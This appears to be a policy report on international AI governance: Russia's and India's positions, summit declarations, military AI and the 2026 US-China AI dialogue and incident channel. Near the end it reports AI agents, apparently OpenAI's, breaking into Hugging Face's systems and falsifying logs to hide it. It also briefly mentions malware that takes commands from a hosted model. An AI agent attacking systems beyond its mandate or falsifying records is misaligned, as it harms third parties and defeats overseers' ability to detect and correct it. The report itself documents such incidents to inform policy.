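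Sber and Yandex do most of Russia's AI development. Sber, the state-controlled bank, makes the GigaChat models, helped to draft the 2019 strategy and hosts the conference where Putin usually gives his main speech on AI. Yandex, which runs Russia's largest search engine, makes Alice AI. Its Dutch parent sold the Russian business to Russian investors in 2024. The government controls Sber and has great influence over Yandex, so it could probably get either company to follow an instruction without a new law.

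### Russia's 2026 AI law

Putin signed Russia's first dedicated AI law in July 2026. It took effect on 1 September, although many of its main provisions apply only from 1 March 2027. The law covers general-purpose models with at least 1 billion parameters, including many that are far from the frontier. By the usual estimate, training a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold.

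The law's main purpose is to favour Russian products. Developers can apply for one of two labels, as Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains. For a "sovereign" model, a Russian-controlled company must carry out every stage of development and be able to reproduce the training. A "national" model can include foreign components if they have an open-source licence. Both must run in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia and comply with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The government can reserve sensitive uses, such as state information systems, for models with these labels, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

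Only developers of labelled models have safety duties, and a developer can avoid them by not seeking a label. Those with duties must secure the model, write rules for operating it and keep technical documents that let others assess whether it is safe to use. The law doesn't specify which security measures they must take, and it creates no general duty to test for dangerous capabilities or report incidents.

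The original bill was stricter, but lawmakers removed a ban on cross-border AI services and rules on liability for harm after a presidential council criticised parts of the draft, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Systems already in use have until September 2032 to adapt. The Duma's speaker, Vyacheslav Volodin, called the result a framework and promised to return to its main provisions by the end of the year, according to the State Duma. A committee chairman, Pavel Krasheninnikov, told Interfax in October that a separate bill on authors' rights and liability might follow.

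### Sanctions and Chinese models

Nvidia stopped selling to Russia in March 2022, and TSMC stopped making Russian-designed processors. Smugglers and traders in third countries have supplied some chips since then, but in smaller numbers and at higher prices. About 100,000 IT specialists also left Russia in 2022, according to its digital minister. Putin has ordered more nuclear power for AI, but that does not relieve the chip shortage.

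Russia can get around part of this problem with open-weight models, because adapting one takes far less computing power than training a new one. Russian businesses are increasingly switching to Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, according to UA.News' *The Russian State Duma called for preparations for war using AI* (2026). UA.News is a Ukrainian outlet with an interest in presenting Russia as dependent, but the rules for "national" models allow this practice. An official Russian system could therefore be a Chinese model with additional Russian training. If China restricted open-weight releases, it would limit Russia's future models whether or not Russia had signed any agreement.

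### AI in the war in Ukraine

Drones are the clearest military use of AI in the war in Ukraine. A pilot normally steers an attack drone by radio, and the other side tries to jam the signal. Both Russia and Ukraine use onboard software that recognises a vehicle in the camera image and can keep the drone on course after it loses contact.

In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself, using a small Nvidia computer. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, and while recovered hardware can show that a drone is able to recognise objects, it can't show how often its operators let it choose what to attack. A limit on frontier training would not affect a weapon like this, because its software can run on a computer that weighs a few hundred grams.

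Russian hackers also use AI, and they don't need a Russian model to do it. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that sent requests to Alibaba's Qwen model, hosted on Hugging Face, and received commands to run on the infected computer. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a group that Western governments identify as part of Russian military intelligence.

Putin presents Russia as a victim of such attacks too. He said specialists called October 2026 a "black October" because of a surge in cyberattacks that used AI. That gives Moscow a practical reason to want warnings from others, even if its own services cause some of the incidents.

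### What Russia says about international rules

Russia wants global discussion of AI to happen in the United Nations, where it has a Security Council veto. It objects to a small group of Western countries writing standards for everyone. Putin insists that Russia must set the safety requirements for its own models, which would make it hard for Russia to accept a foreign institute's tests. His position on AI agents leaves more room for agreement. He wants to define which actions agents may not take without human supervision and to require insurance against their mistakes, according to Pravda.ru's *Humanoid robots perform ballet for Putin and Kazakh President Tokayev in Moscow* (2026).

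Russia argues that existing humanitarian law is sufficient to govern autonomous weapons and opposes a new treaty or a moratorium. It accepts that people should remain in control of these weapons but says each state should decide how. It wants to keep the subject in the Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which work by consensus, so any single government can block a result. India thinks a binding treaty is premature, and both countries have voted against UN resolutions on autonomous weapons.

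Some Russian officials sound less committed to human control than others. Alexander Sidyakin, who chairs the Duma's committee on digital development, said people would have minimal involvement in the next war, according to UA.News. He was making a prediction, but it fits badly with a promise to keep humans in charge.

### What India would bring

India has more people than any other country, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said in February 2026 that 100 million people there used ChatGPT every week. An agreement without India would leave out one of the largest groups of people exposed to any failure. If India had helped to shape the rules, other developing countries would also find it harder to dismiss them as a bargain between rich countries and China.

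India's engineers could help more directly by checking models in their own languages, such as Hindi, Tamil and Bengali, as Japanese and Korean testers could in theirs. India could train enough people to do this on a large scale.

The main argument against including India early is that it could slow the talks. In 2014 it held up a World Trade Organization agreement on customs procedures because it wanted protection for its public food stocks. The members settled the dispute within months, and India later ratified the agreement. If India made a similar demand in AI talks, perhaps for computing power or access to models, the other parties would have to give something up. But if they finished the text before asking India to sign, India would have the same grievance it has had about nuclear weapons since 1968.

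### Should Russia be included?

The case for leaving Russia out of commitments on company behaviour is strong. Russia has no frontier developer to regulate, and under a consensus rule it could block decisions the others support. Joint testing would also risk giving Russian intelligence valuable details of how to defeat a model's safeguards.

Russia's arms-control record is also poor. In 2023 it suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, withdrew its ratification of the nuclear test ban, and left the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. New START expired in February 2026. Russia also broke its 1994 promise to respect Ukraine's borders. Russian officials correctly note that the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020, but this gives other countries little reason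 to trust Russia's promises.

Military commitments are different because Russia and the United States hold almost nine tenths of the world's nuclear warheads. An agreement between the United States and China would not prevent an error in a Russian warning system. Some military commitments would still make sense without Russia. The United States and China lose little by keeping people in charge of nuclear launches, for example, but they would be much less willing to limit autonomous drones while Russia built them freely.

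Russia has also kept some narrow promises during its worst disputes with the West. After suspending New START, it said it would continue to notify the United States of ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement. In November 2024 it warned Washington shortly before firing a new missile at Ukraine. Such warnings served Russia's own interest, because the United States might otherwise have mistaken a launch for a nuclear attack.

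A reasonable compromise would be to include Russia in talks on nuclear command and warnings of serious military incidents, but not in talks on testing and release. Neither set of talks should depend on the other's success, or Russia could use its place in the military talks to obstruct those on testing and release.

### The five tests

India fails the capability test for frontier training, but it has jurisdiction over a growing number of data centres, so it could be useful in a commitment to register large clusters. It would be willing to share incident reports and testing methods, but not to accept limits that would constrain only latecomers. It can collect reports of cyber incidents and block an online service, as it did with TikTok, but it can't yet require a developer to test a model. It could also set conditions for companies that sell AI to the state, because IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw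 plans to let only approved firms bid for that work.

Outsiders could check Indian laws and court decisions fairly easily, but India would probably keep its military systems closed to them. India keeps limited technical promises more reliably than large political ones. It and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992, including in 2026, less than a year after a brief conflict between them. But in April 2025 India suspended its participation in a river-sharing treaty with Pakistan that had survived several wars.

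Russia passes the capability test for nuclear forces, cyber operations and autonomous weapons, but not for frontier AI. It is most willing to make promises that don't restrict its weapons, such as an exchange of warnings, and least willing to accept foreign tests of its models or a ban on autonomous weapons. It has the legal power to act on its promises, because Putin commands the armed forces and the government can direct the main developers. But the 2026 law would need many additions before Russia could use it to carry out a promise on dangerous capabilities.

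Russia's worst result is on checkability. It has no independent press or parliament to expose a breach, and its intelligence services routinely deny cyberattacks. Even a simple promise of human control over nuclear weapons would raise questions about Perimeter, a secret Soviet-era system designed to help launch a retaliatory strike if an attack killed the country's leaders. On durability, partners could expect Russia to keep warning them as long as silence would endanger Russia too, but not to observe a limit that put it at a disadvantage in a war.

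## What the eight have already signed together

The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 is the only one from the international AI summits that all eight governments have endorsed, and it requires less of them than any of the earlier ones. Seven of the eight signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. Five signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul in 2024, and a different group of five signed the declaration in Paris in 2025.

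### How to read a signing record

News reports often disagree about how many governments signed. For the New Delhi declaration, Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported 86 countries and two organisations, while Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Governments can also join late, as New Zealand did with Bletchley almost a year after the summit. The host's list is therefore the best source, but its date matters.

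Russia isn't among the countries listed in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), but the list doesn't show whether Russia wasn't invited or chose not to attend. China's absence from the Seoul ministers' statement is more informative. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Chinese officials attended in person and joined the safety discussions, but China did not sign.

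The EU's entries need separate checking. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that all member states' delegations voted before the Paris summit to let the Union endorse the statement. The Goswami report was therefore wrong to list the EU as declining to sign. The EU has no vote in the UN General Assembly, so only its members' votes count there.

Adoption without a vote shows only that no member objected strongly enough to ask for one. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI this way in March 2024, and SecurityWeek's *UN Adopts Resolution Backing Efforts to Ensure Artificial Intelligence is Safe* went too far in concluding that it had the support of all 193 members. Co-sponsoring is a clearer sign of support. China co-sponsored this American-led resolution, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese-led one that July.

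In the table, "did not sign" means a government attended but is not on the list. "Absent" means it is not on the list and may or may not have been invited. "Not opposed" means it voted in favour or did not vote.

| Text | US | China | EU | UK | Japan | South Korea | India | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Absent |
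| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | Signed | Absent | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Absent | Absent |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Absent |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Refused | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed | Signed | Signed | Absent |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
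| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signed | Not eligible | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not eligible | Not eligible | Not eligible |
| US-led UN resolution, March 2024 | Led | Co-sponsored | No vote | Co-sponsored | Co-sponsored | Co-sponsored | Not opposed | Not opposed |
| China-led UN resolution, July 2024 | Co-sponsored | Led | No vote | Not opposed | Not opposed | Not opposed | Not opposed | Not opposed |
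| UN vote appointing the scientific panel, February 2026 | Against | For | No vote | Not opposed | Not opposed | Not opposed | Not opposed | For |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Left to members | Signed | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Absent |
| UN vote on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | For | Abstained | No vote | For | For | For | Against | Against |

Japan, South Korea and the EU are the most consistent signatories, since none of them refused a text it could sign. The United States signed most of the texts from before 2025, but it did so under Joe Biden.

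### What the texts commit governments to

The next table gives the most demanding promise in each text. Most of them leave governments to decide what counts as keeping it.

| Text | Most demanding promise | Can outsiders tell whether it was kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Build policies on frontier risk, including tools for safety testing | Partly; laws and institutes are public, but there is no minimum |
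| Seoul leaders | Build a network of institutes and share information about models | Partly; the network exists, but much of the sharing is private |
| Seoul ministers | Develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit | Yes; the Paris statement contained none |
| Paris | Create observatories to study AI's effects on work | Yes, but only whether they exist |
| New Delhi | Continue cooperating on voluntary initiatives | No; nothing would clearly count as a breach |
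| Council of Europe convention | Keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights | Partly, through reports that parties must file once it is in force |
| US-led resolution | Stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law | No; nobody decides which systems those are |
| China-led resolution | Help developing countries build AI capacity | No; there are no amounts or dates |
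| UN scientific panel | Publish a yearly report | Yes |
| Seoul military blueprint | Keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | No; there are no inspections |
| Autonomous weapons resolution | Have the UN collect governments' views and report on them | Yes |

The Seoul ministers' promise is unusual because it had a subject and a deadline. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) contains the full text, which gives examples of capabilities that could pose severe risks, such as helping terrorists make chemical or biological weapons, or evading human oversight through deception or unapproved self-replication. Governments still had to decide what level of these capabilities was too high, and the ministers planned to work on that with companies and researchers.

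The British press release announced that countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds, but the ministers had signed up only to "the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit. The Paris statement contained no proposals, so the promise had clearly failed, though no minister had strictly broken it. Another promise with the same deadline was kept. The ministers had looked forward to the final version of an international scientific report on AI safety, and the scientists writing it published it in late January 2025, less than two weeks before the summit. They could finish it without waiting for governments to agree on a limit.

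The two UN resolutions of 2024 contain many more recommendations but no way to apply them. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a legal commentary, notes that the American text neither creates rules nor starts a process for drafting them. Both resolutions cover only non-military AI. Razdan's *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes United Nations General Assembly* reports that the Chinese text urges a "non-discriminatory" business environment for AI. The United States co-sponsored that text while blocking sales of advanced chips to China. American officials evidently expected, correctly, that the phrase wouldn't limit their export controls.

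The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the only treaty in the table. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. The United States, the EU and the UK signed the convention when it opened in September 2024, and Japan followed in February 2025. Until the convention enters into force, only the Council's members, the EU and states that helped to draft it can sign. Russia cannot sign because the Council expelled it in 2022. Once the convention is in force, other states can join by invitation.

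Signing didn't bind any of the four. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council members, and it received none in its first year. American ratification looks unlikely under a president who opposes "globalist regulation". A state that ratifies must apply the convention's rules to its public authorities, but it can address the risks from private companies in other ways and can exempt activities that protect national security. The convention doesn't cover national defence. It could strengthen citizens' rights against government use of AI, but it doesn't require testing of frontier models.

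### The companies' promise at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at Seoul, are easier to follow than most of the governments' promises. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, unless it already had one. The framework had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep the risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't do so.

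Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. By March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, 12 of them had published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had theirs before the Seoul summit, so the commitments can account for at most nine of the 12. Several frameworks came out within days of the Paris deadline, which suggests the date made a difference. xAI published only a draft and then missed its own three-month target for a final version.

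The other eight were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute, and the Chinese companies Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax. So none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework on time. No signatory was penalized for missing the deadline.

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a framework, but it is much harder to judge whether the company follows it. The company sets its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. It can also revise the framework, so it could raise a threshold just before releasing a model that would have crossed the old one and still have a published framework.

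The Seoul commitments have probably had more influence as a model for later rules, such as California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Mistral, which missed the Seoul deadline, has since signed the EU code, and this gives the Commission a way to question its safety work. No government had such a way under the Seoul pledge.

### From safety to action and impact

The summits' names show how their purpose changed. Bletchley hosted the AI Safety Summit, Paris the AI Action Summit and New Delhi the AI Impact Summit. At Bletchley, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. The New Delhi Declaration doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety", but it uses "voluntary" ten times. Its one section on security mentions voluntary measures led by industry and a shared library of testing tools.

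The change came partly because each host set its own agenda. France wanted investment and a stronger European AI industry, and President Emmanuel Macron called for less red tape as well as trustworthy AI in his closing speech in Paris, according to DW. India wanted cheaper access to AI for developing countries. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the week brought plenty of investment but few binding commitments.

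The new American administration also disliked the original focus on safety. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*. By then the British government had less reason to defend that focus, since it wanted AI investment too.

The promises from companies changed in the same way. In New Delhi, developers agreed to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages. The data could help governments plan for job losses, and the language work could help testers in countries such as India, but neither promise would make a company hold back a dangerous model.

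There is a good argument for the broader agenda. Only 28 countries took part in Bletchley, so most of the world's governments had no say in it. A health minister in a poor country may reasonably care more about a working diagnostic tool than about a model her country cannot regulate. The broader agenda brought in more governments, including Russia, but it also means that anyone who wants a joint commitment on frontier models can no longer rely on the summits to produce one.

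### The network of safety institutes

Five of the eight (the United States, the EU, the UK, Japan and South Korea) were in a smaller group that continued some of the safety work. On the second day at Bletchley, this group of ten countries and the EU went further than the main declaration and backed cooperation between governments and developers on testing models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The same eleven signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul and stated their intention to build a network of institutes.

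The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. Dropping it from the network's name as well let the United States stay in the group even though its government no longer publicly promoted the group's original purpose.

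The network's members have run joint tests, including one in 2025 on AI agents working in several languages. Officials learn from these tests where two careful teams can get different results from the same model. The network can't make a developer hand over a model or require its members to reveal what they find.

China, India and Russia were not founding members of the network, though Chinese researchers meet some of its members elsewhere. Axios reports that people from safety institutes in Canada, China and Singapore spoke at an event on AI "red lines" during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, and that no American officials did. Such meetings help researchers compare methods, but most joint testing means sharing ways to defeat a model's safeguards, which the network's members would hesitate to give China.

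### Military AI

Governments have found it harder to agree as the texts on military AI have become more specific. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on the subject in The Hague in 2023. There, the United States and China both endorsed a general call for responsible use. India attended but did not endorse it, and the Dutch hosts did not invite Russia. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, signed its list of principles. The UK and South Korea signed, but the United States and China did not.

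The United States also wrote its own political declaration on military AI in 2023, and 54 countries had backed it by 2024. The UK, Japan and South Korea backed it, but China, India and Russia did not. A declaration like this can help allies align their procedures, but it offers them no assurance about their rivals.

The UN vote in December 2023 was on a modest resolution asking the secretary-general to collect views on autonomous weapons. India and Russia still voted against it, partly because they preferred the Geneva talks. The United States voted for it, but in November 2025 it voted with Russia against that year's resolution in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, so the American vote in the table no longer reflects US policy.

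### The refusals in Paris

The Paris statement required very little, yet the UK and the US, which had both signed stronger texts, refused to sign it. A UK government spokesperson told the BBC that the government "agreed with much" of the statement but found that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). Five months later a minister, Baroness Twycross (2025), repeated these reasons in a letter to another member of the House of Lords. She added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity, so it had no objection to the forum itself.

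Many people doubted this explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to see what the government disagreed with. The University of Oxford's expert comment *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* attributed the refusal to alignment with the United States and a preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. Downing Street denied that the decision was about the US, according to The Independent's *AI communique did not reflect UK’s stance on ‘opportunity and security’* (2025).

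Britain and the United States both signed the New Delhi Declaration, although it is no clearer about global governance than the Paris statement and barely touches on national security. If those faults had been decisive in Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement, it should have refused again. Its signature fits the view that Britain was following Washington but does not prove it, because Britain had also signed a trade deal with India in 2025 and did not want to embarrass its host.

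The United States gave no formal reasons for refusing to sign in Paris, as the Law Gazette noted. Vance's speech suggests that it objected to anything that might encourage regulation, and The Independent mentions reports that American officials had questioned the statement's wording, including the phrase "sustainable and inclusive AI". The New Delhi text covers much of the same ground, including AI's demand for energy and poor countries' access to it. But it refers to energy efficiency and "democratizing" AI, and doesn't use the words "sustainable" or "inclusive". The United States seems to have cared more about the wording than the subjects.

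The United States objected to the UN's scientific panel on AI because it was a UN body. The General Assembly created the panel without a vote in August 2025, along with a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, write an annual report and have no regulatory power. A month after the panel's creation, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's members, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The members were approved by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour, as Euronews' *UN creates first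 global AI safety panel* (2026) reported. Less than two weeks later the United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which created no UN body.

The panel finished its first report in time for the Dialogue's opening session in Geneva in July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The session produced a summary by the two chairs and nothing for governments to sign, so it has no row in the table.

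A negotiator who wanted American support for exchanging incident reports would therefore do better to propose it outside the UN and avoid the language of global governance. But China wants the UN at the centre, so this approach could lose its support. In 2024 the two governments avoided this conflict by co-sponsoring each other's resolutions, but neither resolution required them to give anything up.

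## The US-China talks of 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed in writing to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. American officials have since described two further agreements, on military AI and on "joint guardrails", without publishing a text for either. The talks are an early sign of which promises two rivals will make in writing.

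### The 2024 promise on nuclear weapons

The clearest written promise between the two countries on military AI dates from 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru. Both governments recorded, in separate accounts, that the leaders affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The leaders also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, but did not define either word.

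The nuclear promise probably required neither side to give up much, because no leader wants software to start a nuclear war. Two months earlier, China had declined to sign the Seoul blueprint on military AI, which contained a similar promise. It may have objected to other parts of the blueprint, or preferred to make the promise directly to another nuclear power. The Lima promise includes no inspections, so each government has to trust the other to keep it.

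Officials from the two countries had also met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. They issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round of talks before Biden left office.

### From Beijing to New York

According to Fudan University, The Wall Street Journal reported a week before Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing that the two governments were considering an official AI dialogue led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. After the visit, The White House (2026) presented new boards of trade and investment as the "cornerstone" of the results. The AI agreement became public four days after Trump left, when a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in answer to a question about it that the two presidents had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

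The two governments described the rest of the visit differently too. Both used the phrase "strategic stability", but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that they meant different things by it. Washington emphasised commercial deals, while Beijing emphasised a doctrine for the relationship. The vague phrase helped both leaders claim success, but it would be a poor basis for a safety commitment, because each side could later accuse the other of breaking a promise that the other didn't think it had made.

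On 4 September, the Washington think tank ICAS (2026) expected an AI working group to meet before Xi's visit but did not expect a breakthrough. It thought the United States mainly wanted to keep the relationship stable, while China would have preferred more substance.

Trade officials did most of the preparation. Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in its headline but in only one sentence of the article. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that China's commerce ministry later said He Lifeng and Bessent had set up the AI dialogue within the existing trade consultations and had already held its first session.

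This arrangement allows quick decisions, because Bessent and He both report to their leaders. But neither is an AI specialist or commands any soldiers, and a quarrel over tariffs could now interrupt the AI talks. The arrangement also makes it easier for either government to exchange a safety promise for a trade concession.

### The September texts side by side

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), a fact sheet published late on the last evening, gives the American account. China's State Council published its own list of eight results the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both, and the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026)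 reproduces the whole Chinese list. The table compares only the passages on AI.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | AI |
| Purpose of the dialogue | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Meaning of "incident" | Not defined | Not defined |
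| Date for opening the channel | None | None |
| Officials who would run it | Not named | Not named |
| Limits on training, release or military use | None | None |

The sentences match so closely that officials must have negotiated them together, but each government published its own account and neither asked the other to sign anything. These are fairly weak political promises. A government could keep the first by holding a conversation, and the second has no date, so it would be hard to show that either government had broken it.

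The US and Chinese accounts differ mainly on the name. The White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "AI", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and Trump posted that Xi seemed to like the term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording". The name matters little, but the American claim about what Xi had accepted went further than anything China would confirm. Outsiders could check that claim, and the discrepancy is a reason for caution about later claims that they can't check.

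The leaders' public remarks also differed. Before the summit, Trump claimed that leaving the technology alone was "China's position also". At the White House on 24 September, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Two days later, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

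China had called for global rules for years before it accepted a narrow, two-party arrangement. On 28 September a foreign reporter asked Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, about this, observing that the mechanism seemed closer to American thinking than to Chinese. Guo didn't answer directly, according to Sputnik's Chinese service, and repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" at the same press conference. China evidently sees no conflict between working with the UN and dealing privately with its main rival.

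According to the last item on the Chinese list, the two countries' armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This item doesn't mention AI, but it may prove as useful as the AI passage. If one side's autonomous drone strayed into the other side's ships, military officers would need to speak to each other within minutes, and a channel between economic officials would be of little help.

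### What Trump and Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had announced its limits on computing power rented abroad, which took effect on the day of the meeting. Xi still met Trump, so the contacts could survive at least one dispute over chips.

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in several ways that differ in scope. He said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

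These versions would treat the same drone attack differently. Suppose an officer orders an assault and releases 50 drones, each of which then picks its own target. The first version would prohibit this because software chose whom to attack, while the third would allow it because a person launched the operation. Even the strictest version requires only "involvement". An officer who approves a computer's recommendation in three seconds would meet that standard, but might not meet the stronger standard of "control", which Biden and Xi promised over nuclear weapons.

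No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, so China has not confirmed it in writing. The claim comes from Bessent, who runs the Treasury, not the armed forces. It is plausible, since Xi had accepted human control over the use of nuclear weapons and regularly calls for human control of AI, but it is weaker evidence than the Lima promise, which both governments published.

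Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. He warned that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He also thinks experts have worked out too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Officials could sensibly work on such scenarios in the dialogue, since they can discuss an imaginary accident without revealing how their real systems work.

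Trump made the second claim on 20 November, when he told reporters that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He didn't say what the guardrails would contain, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply in each country. The plan is compatible with his attack on "globalist regulation" a day earlier if he objects to international bodies but not to a deal between two leaders. But he announced only an intention, and technology outages at home had given him a political reason to look more careful about AI.

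While in Asia, Trump also met Xi and Vladimir Putin together, the first meeting of the three. KJZZ reports that they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. Those talks could eventually cover AI in nuclear command, but the three have so far made no joint commitment on AI.

### What a working incident channel needs

Both governments have promised an incident channel, but setting up a phone line is easier than preparing each side to use it. Several specialists described the necessary preparations in interviews with VOA. Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says each government must first require its main AI companies to report serious incidents to it, or it will have nothing to pass on. The two governments then need a threshold for warning each other, technical staff to handle the warnings and a way to protect sensitive information.

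| Requirement | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must report serious AI incidents | Under some state laws, but no general federal law | For illegal content and serious network incidents, but not clearly for an escaped agent |
| Threshold for warning the other side | None announced | None announced |
| Named technical staff | None announced; Bessent leads the dialogue | None announced; He Lifeng leads the dialogue |
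| Rules for protecting secrets | None announced | None announced |

California's normal 15-day reporting deadline is far too slow for a crisis. China has somewhat more to build on, because its network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025, generally within four hours. But those rules mainly cover damage to an operator's own network, so a laboratory whose agent attacked someone else's network might not have to report it.

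A company also has to know what happened before it can report it. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack on Hugging Face took place on 11–13 July, but the discovery that OpenAI's own agents were probably responsible came on 20 July. VOA notes that the agents had tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Even a law with a one-hour reporting deadline would not have produced a warning during the attack.

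*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) says it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. Triolo suggests one trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Read literally, Triolo's trigger would have required Washington to tell Beijing about the Hugging Face break-in even though the company attacked was American, whereas Chan's probably would not have.

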